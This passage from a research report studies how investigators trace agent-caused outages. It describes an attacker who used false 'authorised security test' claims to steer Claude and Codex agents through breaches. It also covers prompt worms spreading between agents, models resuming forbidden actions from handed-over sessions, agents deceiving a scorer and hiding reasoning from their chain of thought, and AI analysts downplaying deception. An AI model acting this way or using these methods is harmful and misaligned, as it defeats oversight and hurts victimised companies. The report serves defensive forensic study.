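Investigators have also found attackers' instructions without a model provider's help. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by researchers at the firm OpenAnalysis, is the original account of the 2026 campaign cited earlier as an example of people directing agents. An attacker had broken into a server and installed Claude and Codex agents there. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine, and passed it on. The directory held more than 1,000 agent sessions, with prompts, tool use and the models' reasoning, and records of breaches at at least 14 companies.

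The prompts show that a person was in charge, even though he left most of the work to the agents. He gave orders as vague as "recon this", and Claude chose the methods. In another session, he asked how much ransom the stolen data might bring, and Claude ranked the victims by value. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the logs don't confirm that he made any money. He also had Claude edit a CV with his full name on it, which helped the researchers work out who he probably was.

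Almost every request came with the claim that this was an authorised security test. In all those sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one. The researchers say that often the only difference between a legitimate test and a ransomware attack is "who pays for the report". What someone typed may be false, so an investigator has to look outside the log for a contract or a client who knew about the test. VPNCentral recommends checking such claims against records of the engagement.

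The logs could also be misread because they combined months of ordinary website work with the later attacks under one agent. The attacker had copied a software developer's Claude installation rather than signing up himself. The developer's machine was compromised on 2 February 2026, and the attacker moved the installation to his own server two weeks later. The researchers could separate the ordinary work from the attacks by putting the sessions in chronological order.

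An account name in a provider's records may point to a victim rather than the attacker. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a study of what coding agents leave on a machine, notes that their files may include access tokens and account identifiers for the user's active session. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who, for about three weeks, used an AI access key stolen from one company to attack others. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos researchers also saw signs of hijacked company accounts in prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed.

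Both Talos and OpenAnalysis depended on attackers' mistakes. Careful attackers who run agents on machines they control, or delete their prompt histories, will be missing from such collections. The recovered logs are good evidence about the attackers they came from but weak evidence about how often attackers leave their instructions behind.

### Who gave the instruction

The OpenAnalysis attacker and OpenAI's agents both stole credentials and moved through other companies' systems at machine speed, so a victim could have found similar evidence in both cases. The instructions differed, since the attacker asked his agents to investigate companies and value what they stole, while OpenAI's employees had given theirs a benchmark task. Anthropic's September report concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

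Investigators therefore need *instruction provenance*, the recorded chain from an agent's action back to the person, agent or document whose instruction led to it. This record could change which explanation is more likely. In the earlier example about signs of a machine intruder, the intruder was 3.5 times as likely to be agents that a person directs as agents that nobody directs. Suppose investigators then obtain the prompts and find only ordinary tasks. If they would find this in 95% of undirected intrusions and in 5% of directed ones, where the attacker has disguised or removed the real orders, the odds become about 5 to 1 for an undirected intrusion. Both percentages are invented, and the real figure for directed intrusions would depend on how easily an attacker could alter the record.

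In the invented outage, engineers at the Irish login service might find that someone or something had used an administrator's password, but find no malicious code. To learn whether anyone ordered the break-in, they would need Vendor B to supply its customer's request and everything the agent read before it used the password. They would also need evidence that the session belonged to that customer, since someone else could have typed the request from a stolen account.

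## How failures spread and how self-copying attacks spread

While the engineers at the login service wait for Vendor B's records, they can study how the failure spread. They and the affected companies already have much of the evidence, such as when each service failed, how quickly requests grew and what brought the service back. How useful it is depends on whether an overload and a self-copying attack spread in recognisably different ways.

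### Code that copies itself

A worm is a program that breaks into a machine and uses it to attack others without human guidance. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured Slammer, a worm that began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and infected only machines whose owners had not installed the patch Microsoft had already released.

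Each copy sent itself to random internet addresses. The number of infected machines therefore followed the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics:

dI/dt = K × I × (1 − I/N)

I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and K is the number of machines that one copy infects per second at the start. While I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and I doubles every 0.69/K seconds. As I approaches N, most copies hit machines that already have the worm, and growth stops.

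K can be estimated from how the worm worked. Early on, each copy probed about 4,000 addresses per second, and about 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. This gives a K of about 0.07 and a doubling time of about 10 seconds. Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 (±1) seconds, which implies a K of about 0.08. The two figures agree well, especially since 75,000 is a lower bound.

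The equation predicts that Slammer, starting from one machine, would infect 90% of the 75,000 machines in under three minutes. Moore and colleagues report only that it passed 90% within ten minutes. After about three minutes, the copies had filled so many network connections that they slowed one another down.

The Slammer worm led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines by overloading networks and database servers, although it contained no code to delete or steal anything. Victims of a self-copying attack may therefore see much the same symptoms as victims of an accidental overload.

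### Requests that multiply

An overload can grow without anything copying itself, because software repeats requests that fail. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers, gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. A second later, the software resends the 100 that failed along with the next 10,100, so 200 fail, then 300, and so on.

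In this example the number of failures grows by the same amount each second, whereas the number of worm infections doubles at regular intervals. Steady growth is therefore some evidence of an overload. Accelerating growth doesn't point to a worm, because an overloaded server can crash and push its requests onto the remaining servers, which then crash sooner.

Retries also multiply across layers of software. If the code in a user's browser, the website's front end and the server behind it each make up to four attempts, one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. An AI agent may add another layer, because its model can call a tool again after the tool's own retries have failed. Four attempts there would raise the maximum to 256.

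A service can also stay down after the cause of the overload is gone, as AWS's server management did in October 2025. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a metastable failure. For example, a service might handle 3,000 requests per second with a database that can answer only 300, because a cache of recent answers handles the other 90%. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database and time out. No answers come back to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

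According to *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a service will always recover by itself if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which retries and similar effects can multiply the load. Suppose the Irish login service can handle 9,000 logins per second and each client makes at most three attempts, so the safe load is anything below 3,000. At a normal load of 4,000, the service has more than half its capacity to spare, but once every login times out, the clients will make 12,000 attempts per second, and the service would stay down even if the price returned to normal.

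Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 such failures at 11 organisations, the longest lasting more than three days. Retries kept more than half of them going. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs made up about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a load spike. None of the triggers they list is an attack, but several are listed only as "load spike", which doesn't show who caused the spike.

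### Text that agents pass on

A planted instruction can also copy itself from one agent to the next. In Morris II, an early experiment, the attacker put an instruction in an email. When an AI assistant later looked up that email to help write a reply, it would follow the instruction and leak data. It would also include the instruction in its own message, which passed it to the next assistant. In Prompt Infection, agents on the same team passed an instruction to one another. Agent Smith used a manipulated image, which spread through as many as a million simulated agents as they chatted in random pairs. Each infected agent met only one other agent per round, so the number of infected agents could at most double each round, and reaching a million took at least 20 rounds.

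*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) criticises Morris II and Prompt Infection for relying on handmade attacks that did not persist between sessions. It describes a worm that agents store in files and read again later, without a person clicking on anything. The worm made three hops between agents running on different software. Investigators would be more likely to find this worm because it leaves copies on disk.

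The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses a language model to examine each machine, write an attack to suit it, gain administrator access and start a new copy of the worm. It spread across a realistic test network using a model that ran locally, so no model provider would have had logs of the attack.

*AgentWorm* (2026) measured how often attacks on individual agents succeeded, then calculated how far they would spread if, in each cycle, every agent contacted five others and people cleaned up 5% of infected agents. Because cleaned agents could be reinfected, the calculated infection level settled at about 95 to 97% of agents. Nobody observed a network reaching that level.

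Mistakes can spread between agents in the same way. Reid and colleagues cite a study of agents that plan, carry out and check work in sequence. A flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the errors. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent an outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many others came to rely on it. In five of the six common frameworks they tested (the software that connects agents into teams), every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a reviewer.

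When agents worked in a chain, the error spread in steps, and when a central agent gave out the work, it reached everyone at once. When all agents could read one another's messages, the error reached nearly everyone within three steps. In an epidemic model that Xie and colleagues fitted to these results, an agent in this last arrangement that had adopted the error passed it to any given colleague with a probability of 0.37 per round. If four of an agent's colleagues have the error, the agent has an 84% chance (1 − 0.63⁴) of adopting it in the next round. The fitted rate at which agents dropped the error was at most 2.5% per round, so almost any error would grow.

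Xie and colleagues use the same equations for the spread of accidental and planted errors. An investigator can therefore use the shape of the curve to work out how the agents were connected, but can learn almost nothing from it about who started the error. The error's wording might be better evidence. When the researchers inserted a false claim into the messages without any framing, it seldom affected the final result, but when they presented it as company policy or as confirmed by an administrator, it did so in 85 to 100% of runs in five frameworks. However, genuine company notices use the same language, and the accidental error had spread because it was in an agent's standing instructions, which also carry authority.

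Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested how four versions of the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models respond when they take over another agent's bad behaviour, using 20 invented workplace scenarios. The models did harm in 0 to 5% of ordinary tasks. When they received the record of an earlier session that had been about to take a forbidden action, and the message "Continue", they carried out the action in 40 to 95% of scenarios. When the researchers asked for the action directly, the models complied in 10 to 90%.

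In a separate test, Wu and colleagues cut the earlier session short at different points. One of the GLM models did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the cut left a complete command waiting, and in none of the 38 where the cut fell mid-text. Investigators should therefore look in a trace for commands that one agent prepared and another carried out.

Wu and colleagues also explain how a very rare error could start an outbreak without an attacker. If agents go wrong in one decision out of a million, the chance of at least one error in three million independent decisions is 95%. The behaviour then spreads if each affected agent passes it, on average, to more than one other. If 40% of the agents exposed to the behaviour adopt it, each affected agent would have to reach more than 2.5 others before it recovered or someone stopped it. If 95% adopt it, reaching just over one would be enough. Wu and colleagues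 warn that such numbers can't be taken directly from their experiment, which covered only one handoff and no chain of agents.

### Load, software version or contact

Investigators can compare when each service or agent began to misbehave with its load, software version and earlier contacts. Slammer infected only unpatched machines, so its spread depended on software version. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, misbehavior spread through contact between agents. In the invented outage, the login service should slow down when requests exceed its capacity, and the payment companies should fail when their logins do, whatever software they run.

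Vendor C is a control because its agents use a different model and have no contact with the others. If the agents of all three began rebooking and reordering soon after they read the new price, the price is a better explanation than a faulty model or an infectious message. If only the agents of A and B did so, investigators should look at the American model provider. A weakness in a shared model could affect many companies. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that 12 of 15 published designs for AI trading systems used models from the GPT-4 family.

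None of the three patterns shows whether a failure was deliberate. An overload spreads according to load even if an intruder started it by entering a false price. A faulty update can affect machines according to their software version, just as a worm does, and the Cloudflare outage affected customers differently depending on the version they used. A failure that spreads by contact may be an honest mistake that agents are passing on. The adaptive worm described above might follow neither version nor load, because it finds a different weakness on each machine.

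### The same text in many agents

A self-copying prompt should appear in both the text an agent reads and the text it sends, in one agent after another. In the invented outage, all three vendors' traces would contain the same price, but the agents would place different orders for different customers, and none would repeat an instruction it had read. Investigators can therefore search for passages that appear in both the inputs and outputs of many agents.

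Slammer was unusually easy to search for because every copy was the same small packet, sent to a port that few other programs used. Many sites were blocking it within an hour. Text that spreads between agents is harder to search for because agents reword what they read. Xie and colleagues warn that matching text can miss cases, since an agent can rely on a false claim without repeating it. The developers of the file-based worm designed its text to survive summarising and paraphrasing.

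Xie and colleagues suggest replaying the message logs instead, splitting each message into claims and linking every claim to the earlier ones it depends on. This could lead investigators to the agent that introduced a claim, if all three vendors hand over their agents' messages.

Agents can also pass on a trick that no attacker planted, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board in July 2026. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents could all have found the same board through a hidden channel, similar inputs, independent discovery or the public internet. Agents running on the same model may also produce nearly the same sentence because they share the same tendencies. The order of events can help rule out copying, because an agent that used a passage before it could have read it did not copy it from another agent.

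### What the victims have in common

Payments failed in Germany, Australia and Canada. The affected companies all use the same Irish login service, but the three countries are also allies, which might suggest a political motive. Investigators can test the two explanations by checking companies that fit only one of them. If payment companies with a different login service stayed up in those countries, and the Irish service's customers in politically neutral countries went down, the shared service explains the pattern without a political motive.

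This test provides little evidence about whether someone attacked the login service itself. An adversary who wanted to disrupt three countries might choose a service that companies in all three depend on, and the list of victims would look the same as after an accident. Investigators need evidence from inside the service to tell an attack from an accident.

An attack can also hit victims with no strategic value. Somebody wrote the Slammer worm, but it picked its victims at random, and all of them ran an unpatched database. About 43% of the addresses that Moore and colleagues recorded for Slammer were in the United States, 12% in South Korea and 6% in China, a mix that a government seems unlikely to have chosen. When agents share a market instead of a service, as the trading firms did in the 2010 flash crash, investigators should look for the prices or other signals that the victims' agents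 all read.

### Whether removing load ends the outage

An overload should end when enough of the load is gone. The engineers could block automated logins for a few minutes, see whether the service recovers, and then readmit clients gradually. They would have to cut the load well below normal. In the example with a capacity of 9,000, the service would recover at 3,000 logins per second but not at the normal 4,000. An investigator who expected the service to recover when the price did might wrongly conclude that someone was still attacking it.

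Even a large cut in load may not produce a clear result. Huang and colleagues describe a test at Twitter in which engineers reduced the load on a core service three times, but the service stayed below its performance target for many minutes, until they restarted it. The cause was a build-up of work in the servers' memory, and no attacker was involved.

If the service recovers when the load is lowered, investigators can largely rule out code that deleted its data or disabled its machines, because lowering the load would not repair that damage. They can't rule out a flood of traffic from an attacker, because blocking it would also let the service recover. An attacker might also have started the overload with a short burst of traffic, with retries then sustaining it. Investigators should therefore keep looking after they find an innocent trigger. In the collection by Huang and colleagues, 45%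 of the failures had more than one trigger, so a genuine price change and a deliberate burst of logins could both have contributed.

A self-copying attack might return after engineers readmit the traffic, because infected agents can reinfect cleaned ones. In the invented outage, an overload caused only by the price change should not return once the price and retries are back to normal. But an infectious instruction can also make agents overload a system. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier attack called CORBA, in which harmless-looking text made agents send one another useless messages until they could no longer work together. Blocking the messages would relieve the overload but leave the text in the agents' records.

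### A first victim or a simultaneous start

A worm infects one machine first, and the order of later infections should fit a spread from machine to machine. A shared signal, such as a price change, can trigger many agents at once. A simultaneous start therefore fits an emergent failure, but it also fits malware set to run at a certain time.

Small differences in start time can help distinguish agents reacting to a price change from malware set to start at a fixed time. Suppose Vendor A's agents check the price every minute and Vendor B's every five minutes. If the price set them off, most of B's agents would start later than A's, each after its own check. Malware set for 09:00 would start at all the vendors at 09:00, including on machines that had not yet read the new price. A false price would produce the same delays as a real one, so this comparison can't rule out an attacker who used a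 false price to set off the agents.

Investigators may not be able to establish the order in which a fast worm infected machines. Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, so investigators would need clocks that agreed to within a few seconds across many companies. Moore and colleagues could not tell exactly when most machines were infected, and their best data ended after about 2 minutes and 40 seconds. A worm could spread even faster if its author listed the vulnerable machines in advance. In a 2004 simulation by Staniford, Moore and colleagues, quoted in *The math behind Flash Worms*, such a worm reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Logs that record time in whole seconds would make those infections look simultaneous.

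A worm could also spread quietly and wait. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated version of Slammer could have stopped scanning once it had infected every vulnerable machine, then done its damage later. The outage would then begin everywhere at once, and the first infection would appear in logs from days or months before. An investigator who finds a simultaneous start should therefore search the earlier logs for signs of spread before ruling out self-copying code.

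### What the simulations leave out

Most of the agent experiments are small. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) follows errors through chains of two to seven agents, and its main results come from 1,250 responses. An outage across several countries could involve many thousands of agents from companies that never agreed to work together. In the larger simulations, researchers have to simplify how agents meet. Agent Smith paired agents at random, and *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) describes a published model that reduces the network to a single contact rate. A single average rate would hide differences like the one Xie and colleagues found in their experiments, where an error in a central agent reached every agent, while the same error in an outer agent reached only 10 to 16%.

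Most of the experiments also count how many agents adopt an instruction or an error, but don't measure how the agents' traffic affects a service shared by unrelated users. An outage could end the contagion that caused it, because agents that can't log in can't pass anything on, much as Slammer slowed down when it filled the networks. The models of overload describe queues and retries well, but they usually assume that clients follow fixed rules, whereas an agent may give up, switch suppliers or look for a way around a limit.

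Engineers can still use simulation to check a particular explanation. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulators and imitation services to predict when a service is vulnerable. The login service's engineers could build such a model and feed it the logins recorded before 09:20, leaving out automatic retries so that the model generates its own. If the model collapses at about the right time, the agents' ordinary traffic was enough to cause the outage, whether the price was real or false. If it stays up, something else probably contributed, such as Vendor B's agent removing the limit on login attempts. The result would depend on the retry rate the engineers assume for the agents, and only the vendors' traces contain the actual rate.

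## How accurately a cause can be found in agent logs

Even if the three vendors hand over every trace from the morning of the outage, someone still has to find the step that caused it. Researchers have measured how often people and language models find that step, mostly for failures inside a single team of agents, where the log is fairly complete and everyone knows the task failed.

### The Who&When benchmark

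*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which many later studies use. It has 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents tried to answer a question together. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, and its logs have up to 130 steps. The task is to name the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made the decisive error.

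An error is decisive if correcting that one action, and letting the later actions follow from the correction, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors meet this test, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure of 15 to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, read the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for finding the responsible agent (54% correct), and reading step by step was best for finding the step with the error (14%). The short logs have so few steps that a random guess finds the right one 19% of the time, and GPT-4o did worse than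 that when it read them whole. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

GPT-4o found the cause more accurately when it had the correct answer to the agents' original question. An outage investigator knows that the service should have stayed up, but usually has no list of what each agent should have done.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models are much better at this. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five recent commercial models on part of Who&When. The best of them found the right step in 52% of the short logs and 39% of the long ones. These percentages fit test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs. If so, 39% is 11 of the 28 long logs, and the true rate for long logs could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nearly 60%.

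Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small open Qwen model. The classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. The activations therefore contained information that was missing from the model's answers. To use this method, an investigator would need access to a model's internals and labelled examples to train on.

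A model trained on labelled failures can be much less accurate on logs from another source. The model in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 63% of test cases from the collection it was trained on, but in only 20% of the Who&When logs. The lower figure is more relevant here because nobody has a collection of labelled outages across companies. The model's predictions were still useful to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model, whose share of correct steps rose from 22% to 43% when it received them along with the log.

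*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. The paper's method first summarises segments of the log to find suspicious steps, then checks the original text to see whether each error began at that step or came from an earlier instruction. It found the exact step in 24% of runs, against 13% for the best older method, and came within five steps in 37%. It named the right role in 51% of runs, but always naming the role most often at fault in each of the five data sources would have scored 40%.

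| Test | Reader | Right agent or role | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | Best GPT-4o result, 2025 | 54% | 26% |
| Who&When, short logs | Best 2026 result in Zheng and colleagues | 67% | 52% |
| Who&When, long logs | Best GPT-4o result, 2025 | 55% | 9% |
| Who&When, long logs | Best 2026 result in Zheng and colleagues | 82% | 39% |
| All of Who&When | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with predictions from Jiang and colleagues | 67% | 43% |
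| LongRCA Bench | Method of Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51% | 24% |

The best figures for agent and step often come from different models or methods.

### How far people agree

Some researchers classify failures by type instead of looking for the step that caused them. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes one such catalogue, MAST, by Cemri and colleagues. MAST draws on more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks and lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. Expert annotators who analyzed 150 of the traces reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

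*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the catalogue to its own agents. The most frequent failures were repeating steps without progress (15.7%) and acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%). The first is relevant to the login outage because repeated steps can add load. But the type of failure does not identify the cause, since an agent may repeat a step because it is confused or because a service has stopped responding.

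People agree less about which step caused a failure when the log is long. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on customer-service runs of about 29 steps and 0.67 on programming runs of about 120. In LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Judging how agents coordinate can also be hard. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), agreement among four experts was only 0.398 on whether agents had properly grounded what they told one another.

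People don't always agree on the cause, so a model's 24% on LongRCA Bench looks less poor than it otherwise would, and some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. Expert reviewers settled the disagreements before anyone scored a model, but a different panel might have settled some differently.

Asking several models does not remove the problem. In *ReCast* (2026), three models from different companies labeled 1,496 failed runs. All the valid answers named the same step in 766 runs, about half. In 384 runs no step had a majority, so people had to decide. Even when the models agree, they may share a mistake, as the three companies with the same malware scanner could in the earlier example.

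### Why the decisive step is hard to find

An error can cause damage long before anyone notices it. In one LongRCA run, an agent helping to plan a trip read the nightly price of a room as the price of two nights. Later agents checked the plan repeatedly and corrected a different mistake in the budget, but never fixed the room price. Half of the runs in that benchmark continued for 48 steps or more after the decisive error. In *MAESTRO* (2026), 75% of the failures produced no error signal, only an answer that looked plausible but was unusable. When a login service collapses, the first unusual order may have looked like all the others.

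The answer also depends on how one defines a cause. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which one agent invents a fact that a second agent should have checked but did not. They blame the second agent, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent is to blame, because its error came first and correcting it would have saved the run. If Vendor B had an agent whose job was to stop unusual orders, the cause of the outage could be a different agent under each definition, even with the same log.

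An outage may have several causes, each enough to produce it alone. Suppose the price change and a deliberate burst of logins happened at the same moment, and either would have overloaded the login service. Removing just one leaves the service down, so neither is decisive, and an investigator who tests them separately might conclude that the burst was harmless. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for methods that identify sets of causes and how much each contributed, instead of a single responsible point.

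Finally, agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice, because a language model can respond differently to the same input and the websites and prices it reads change. If an agent behaves well when investigators rerun it, they learn that the failure doesn't always happen, but not why it happened the first time.

### Replaying a run with one element changed

Investigators can deal with some of this by replaying the run many times. They restore the agent to the point just before the suspected step, change one thing, such as a sentence on a web page, and let it continue. They also need to replay it from that point with nothing changed, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a different outcome came from the change or from chance.

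If Vendor B kept the full text, investigators could run the agent 20 times with the sentence that someone may have planted on a supplier's page and 20 times without it. If the agent places the strange orders in 16 of the runs with the sentence and one of the runs without it, the sentence almost certainly changes its behaviour. A difference of three runs to one would show very little. The result applies to that model with those instructions and inputs. The test doesn't show who wrote the sentence, or that one agent's orders were enough to bring down the service.

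Replay has improved accuracy only slightly in tests so far. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures along with the software needed to rerun them. An AI reader found the right step in 30.3% of cases when it only studied the full logs, and in 33.3% when it could also rerun the system from the steps it suspected. The gain may be small partly because replay tests only the steps the reader has already proposed, so it doesn't help find a cause the reader overlooked.

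Ten possible causes can occur in 1,024 combinations, so running each combination 20 times would take more than 20,000 runs. Investigators could instead test the ten causes one at a time and then the 45 pairs. This would catch the price change and the burst of logins together but miss any case with three sufficient causes.

Investigators also need access to the model to test what the agents would have done under other conditions. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated the internal model that had run most of the agents and restricted access to it, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it. According to OpenAI, its own researchers couldn't either. That may have been a sensible safety measure, but it meant that the researchers could study only what the agents had done. In the login outage, Vendor C could keep a copy of its open model, while Vendors A and B would depend on the American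 provider to keep the same version running.

### Reading 1,300 traces

In their investigation of a real incident, Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 logs and spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search favours agents that took part in the attack, so counting participants in that set would overestimate their share. The later set of 1,196 came from a search for the name of the message board. On their last visit, the researchers also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

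The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Even if OpenAI had picked those 20 at random and all of them had matched, up to about 14% of the other estimates could still be wrong. Estimated times are good enough to show when activity rose and fell over several days, but they may not show which of two agents acted first within the same minute. Comparing the start times of Vendor A's and Vendor B's agents would need that precision.

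The researchers believe they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests.

The AI analysts that read most of the material made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when it made a figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. This bias would be a particular problem for an investigator trying to establish intent, because it makes an agent's conduct seem more innocent than it was.

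Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI. That is about $300 per transcript. Traces of agents that buy hotel linen should be much shorter and cheaper to read, but an outage could involve many more of them. At $300 each, reading 10,000 traces would cost $3 million.

### The chain of thought as evidence of intent

An agent's chain of thought may show why it took the actions recorded in its log. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that intent often appears in the reasoning text before any action reflects it. They cite a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, considered doing badly on purpose but then answered honestly, so its final answer gave no sign that it had considered this.

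A model does not always write down what influenced it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. OpenAI researchers reported the same year that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

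The hint experiment can give a rough idea of how strongly the lack of any mention of a planted instruction suggests that there wasn't one. Suppose a planted instruction steered Vendor B's agent, and the agent would mention such an instruction 25 to 39% of the time. Its reasoning would then contain no mention in 61 to 75% of cases, compared with nearly all cases if no instruction had been planted. Finding no mention therefore favours "no planted instruction" by a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1.6. A mention would be much stronger evidence, because an agent that had read no such instruction would rarely describe one, and investigators could look for the text in the agent's inputs. These rates come from older models answering test questions. An agent that has to plan a long series of actions may need to write down more of its reasoning, so investigators would have to run a similar test on the model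 involved.

An agent's written reasoning is more convincing when it agrees with what the agent did. At OpenAI, many agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a scorer when they could already have submitted the right answers. This makes little sense unless they believed, as they had written, that the scorer would check their methods. Their messages to one another also suggested that they believed this. Wijk and colleagues add that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which should reduce the pressure on a model to hide its reasons in them.

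Even an honest chain of thought shows only what the agent believed its purpose was. The OpenAnalysis logs contain false claims of authorised testing, and an agent that believed them could have reasoned like a conscientious tester throughout.

### From the laboratory to an outage across companies

The benchmark scores probably overstate how often investigators would find the cause of the login outage. Who&When and LongRCA Bench contain only failed runs with one labelled error, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues removed cases whose ambiguity they could not resolve. In an emergent agent failure, every agent may have done its job. A model required to name the agent and step at fault will do so even when no agent made an error, so Vendor A, B or C could get the blame for an ordinary order. Investigators should allow "no single error" as an answer and test how often a model gives it correctly on runs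 in which no individual agent made an error.

LongRCA Bench also excludes injected errors, so its scores do not measure how well a reader would find an attacker's disguised instruction. An attacker who expected an investigation might add an obvious mistake elsewhere to draw attention to the wrong step.

Missing records lower accuracy even within one system. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, leaving mainly outputs, accuracy at identifying the step responsible for a failure fell from 30 to 17%, and accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell from 66 to 54%. They estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers cannot reliably find the cause from outputs alone. The Irish login service would have even fewer records, since it sees only the agents' requests.

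Errors would also accumulate along a chain that crosses companies. If investigators had a 39% chance of finding the right step at each of three vendors, they would get all three right about 6% of the time. With an 82% chance of finding the right agent at each vendor, they would do so 55% of the time. This assumes the errors are independent, but a clear finding at one vendor could well help with the next.

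The cause of an outage can be easier to find than the cause of a single failed task, because thousands of agents leave similar traces. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that GPT-4o, although often wrong about individual logs, still identified the agent that made the most decisive errors overall. Investigators could take 500 random traces and ask a model whether each agent was reacting to the price change. If the model is right 80% of the time and 95% of the agents were reacting, it would answer yes for about 77% of the traces. If only 10% were reacting, it would answer yes for about 26%. These results are easy to tell apart unless the model errs in one direction far more often than investigators think.

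Sampling would be a poor way to look for a mixed case. If one agent in 10,000 read a planted instruction and set off the others, a random sample of 500 traces would include that agent only 5% of the time. Investigators would have to search every trace from every vendor. Kirgis and colleagues recommend designing searches for rare, serious events to miss as little as possible, since people can check the few suspicious results by hand.

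## What agent platforms record today and what the law requires

Investigators can search every vendor's traces only if the vendors still have them. That depends on default settings, contracts with model providers and, for a few kinds of system, the law.

### Default records and how long they last

A vendor's software usually reaches a model through an API, which lets one company's program call another's. OpenAI keeps logs of API use to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep the text of API conversations by default, except for its most capable models, listed in *Covered Models*. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies, customers have to turn on the logging described in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Google Cloud logs prompts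 to detect abuse, and Microsoft records how employees use its Copilot assistant. The table lists these companies' documented defaults, with an agent on a user's own machine and an open model for comparison.

| Service | Default record | Kept for | Can the customer switch it off? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Only with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI |
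| OpenAI API for agents | The same, plus the agent's stored state | State: until deleted | No, but the customer can delete the state | OpenAI and the customer |
| Anthropic API, most models | No conversation text unless safety systems flag it | Flagged text: up to 2 years | No, for flagged text | Anthropic |
| Anthropic API, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 series | Prompts and responses | At least 30 days | Only by special arrangement | Anthropic, mainly through automated review |
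| Anthropic Managed Agents | Full session transcripts | Until deleted | Only by hosting the agents itself | Anthropic and the customer |
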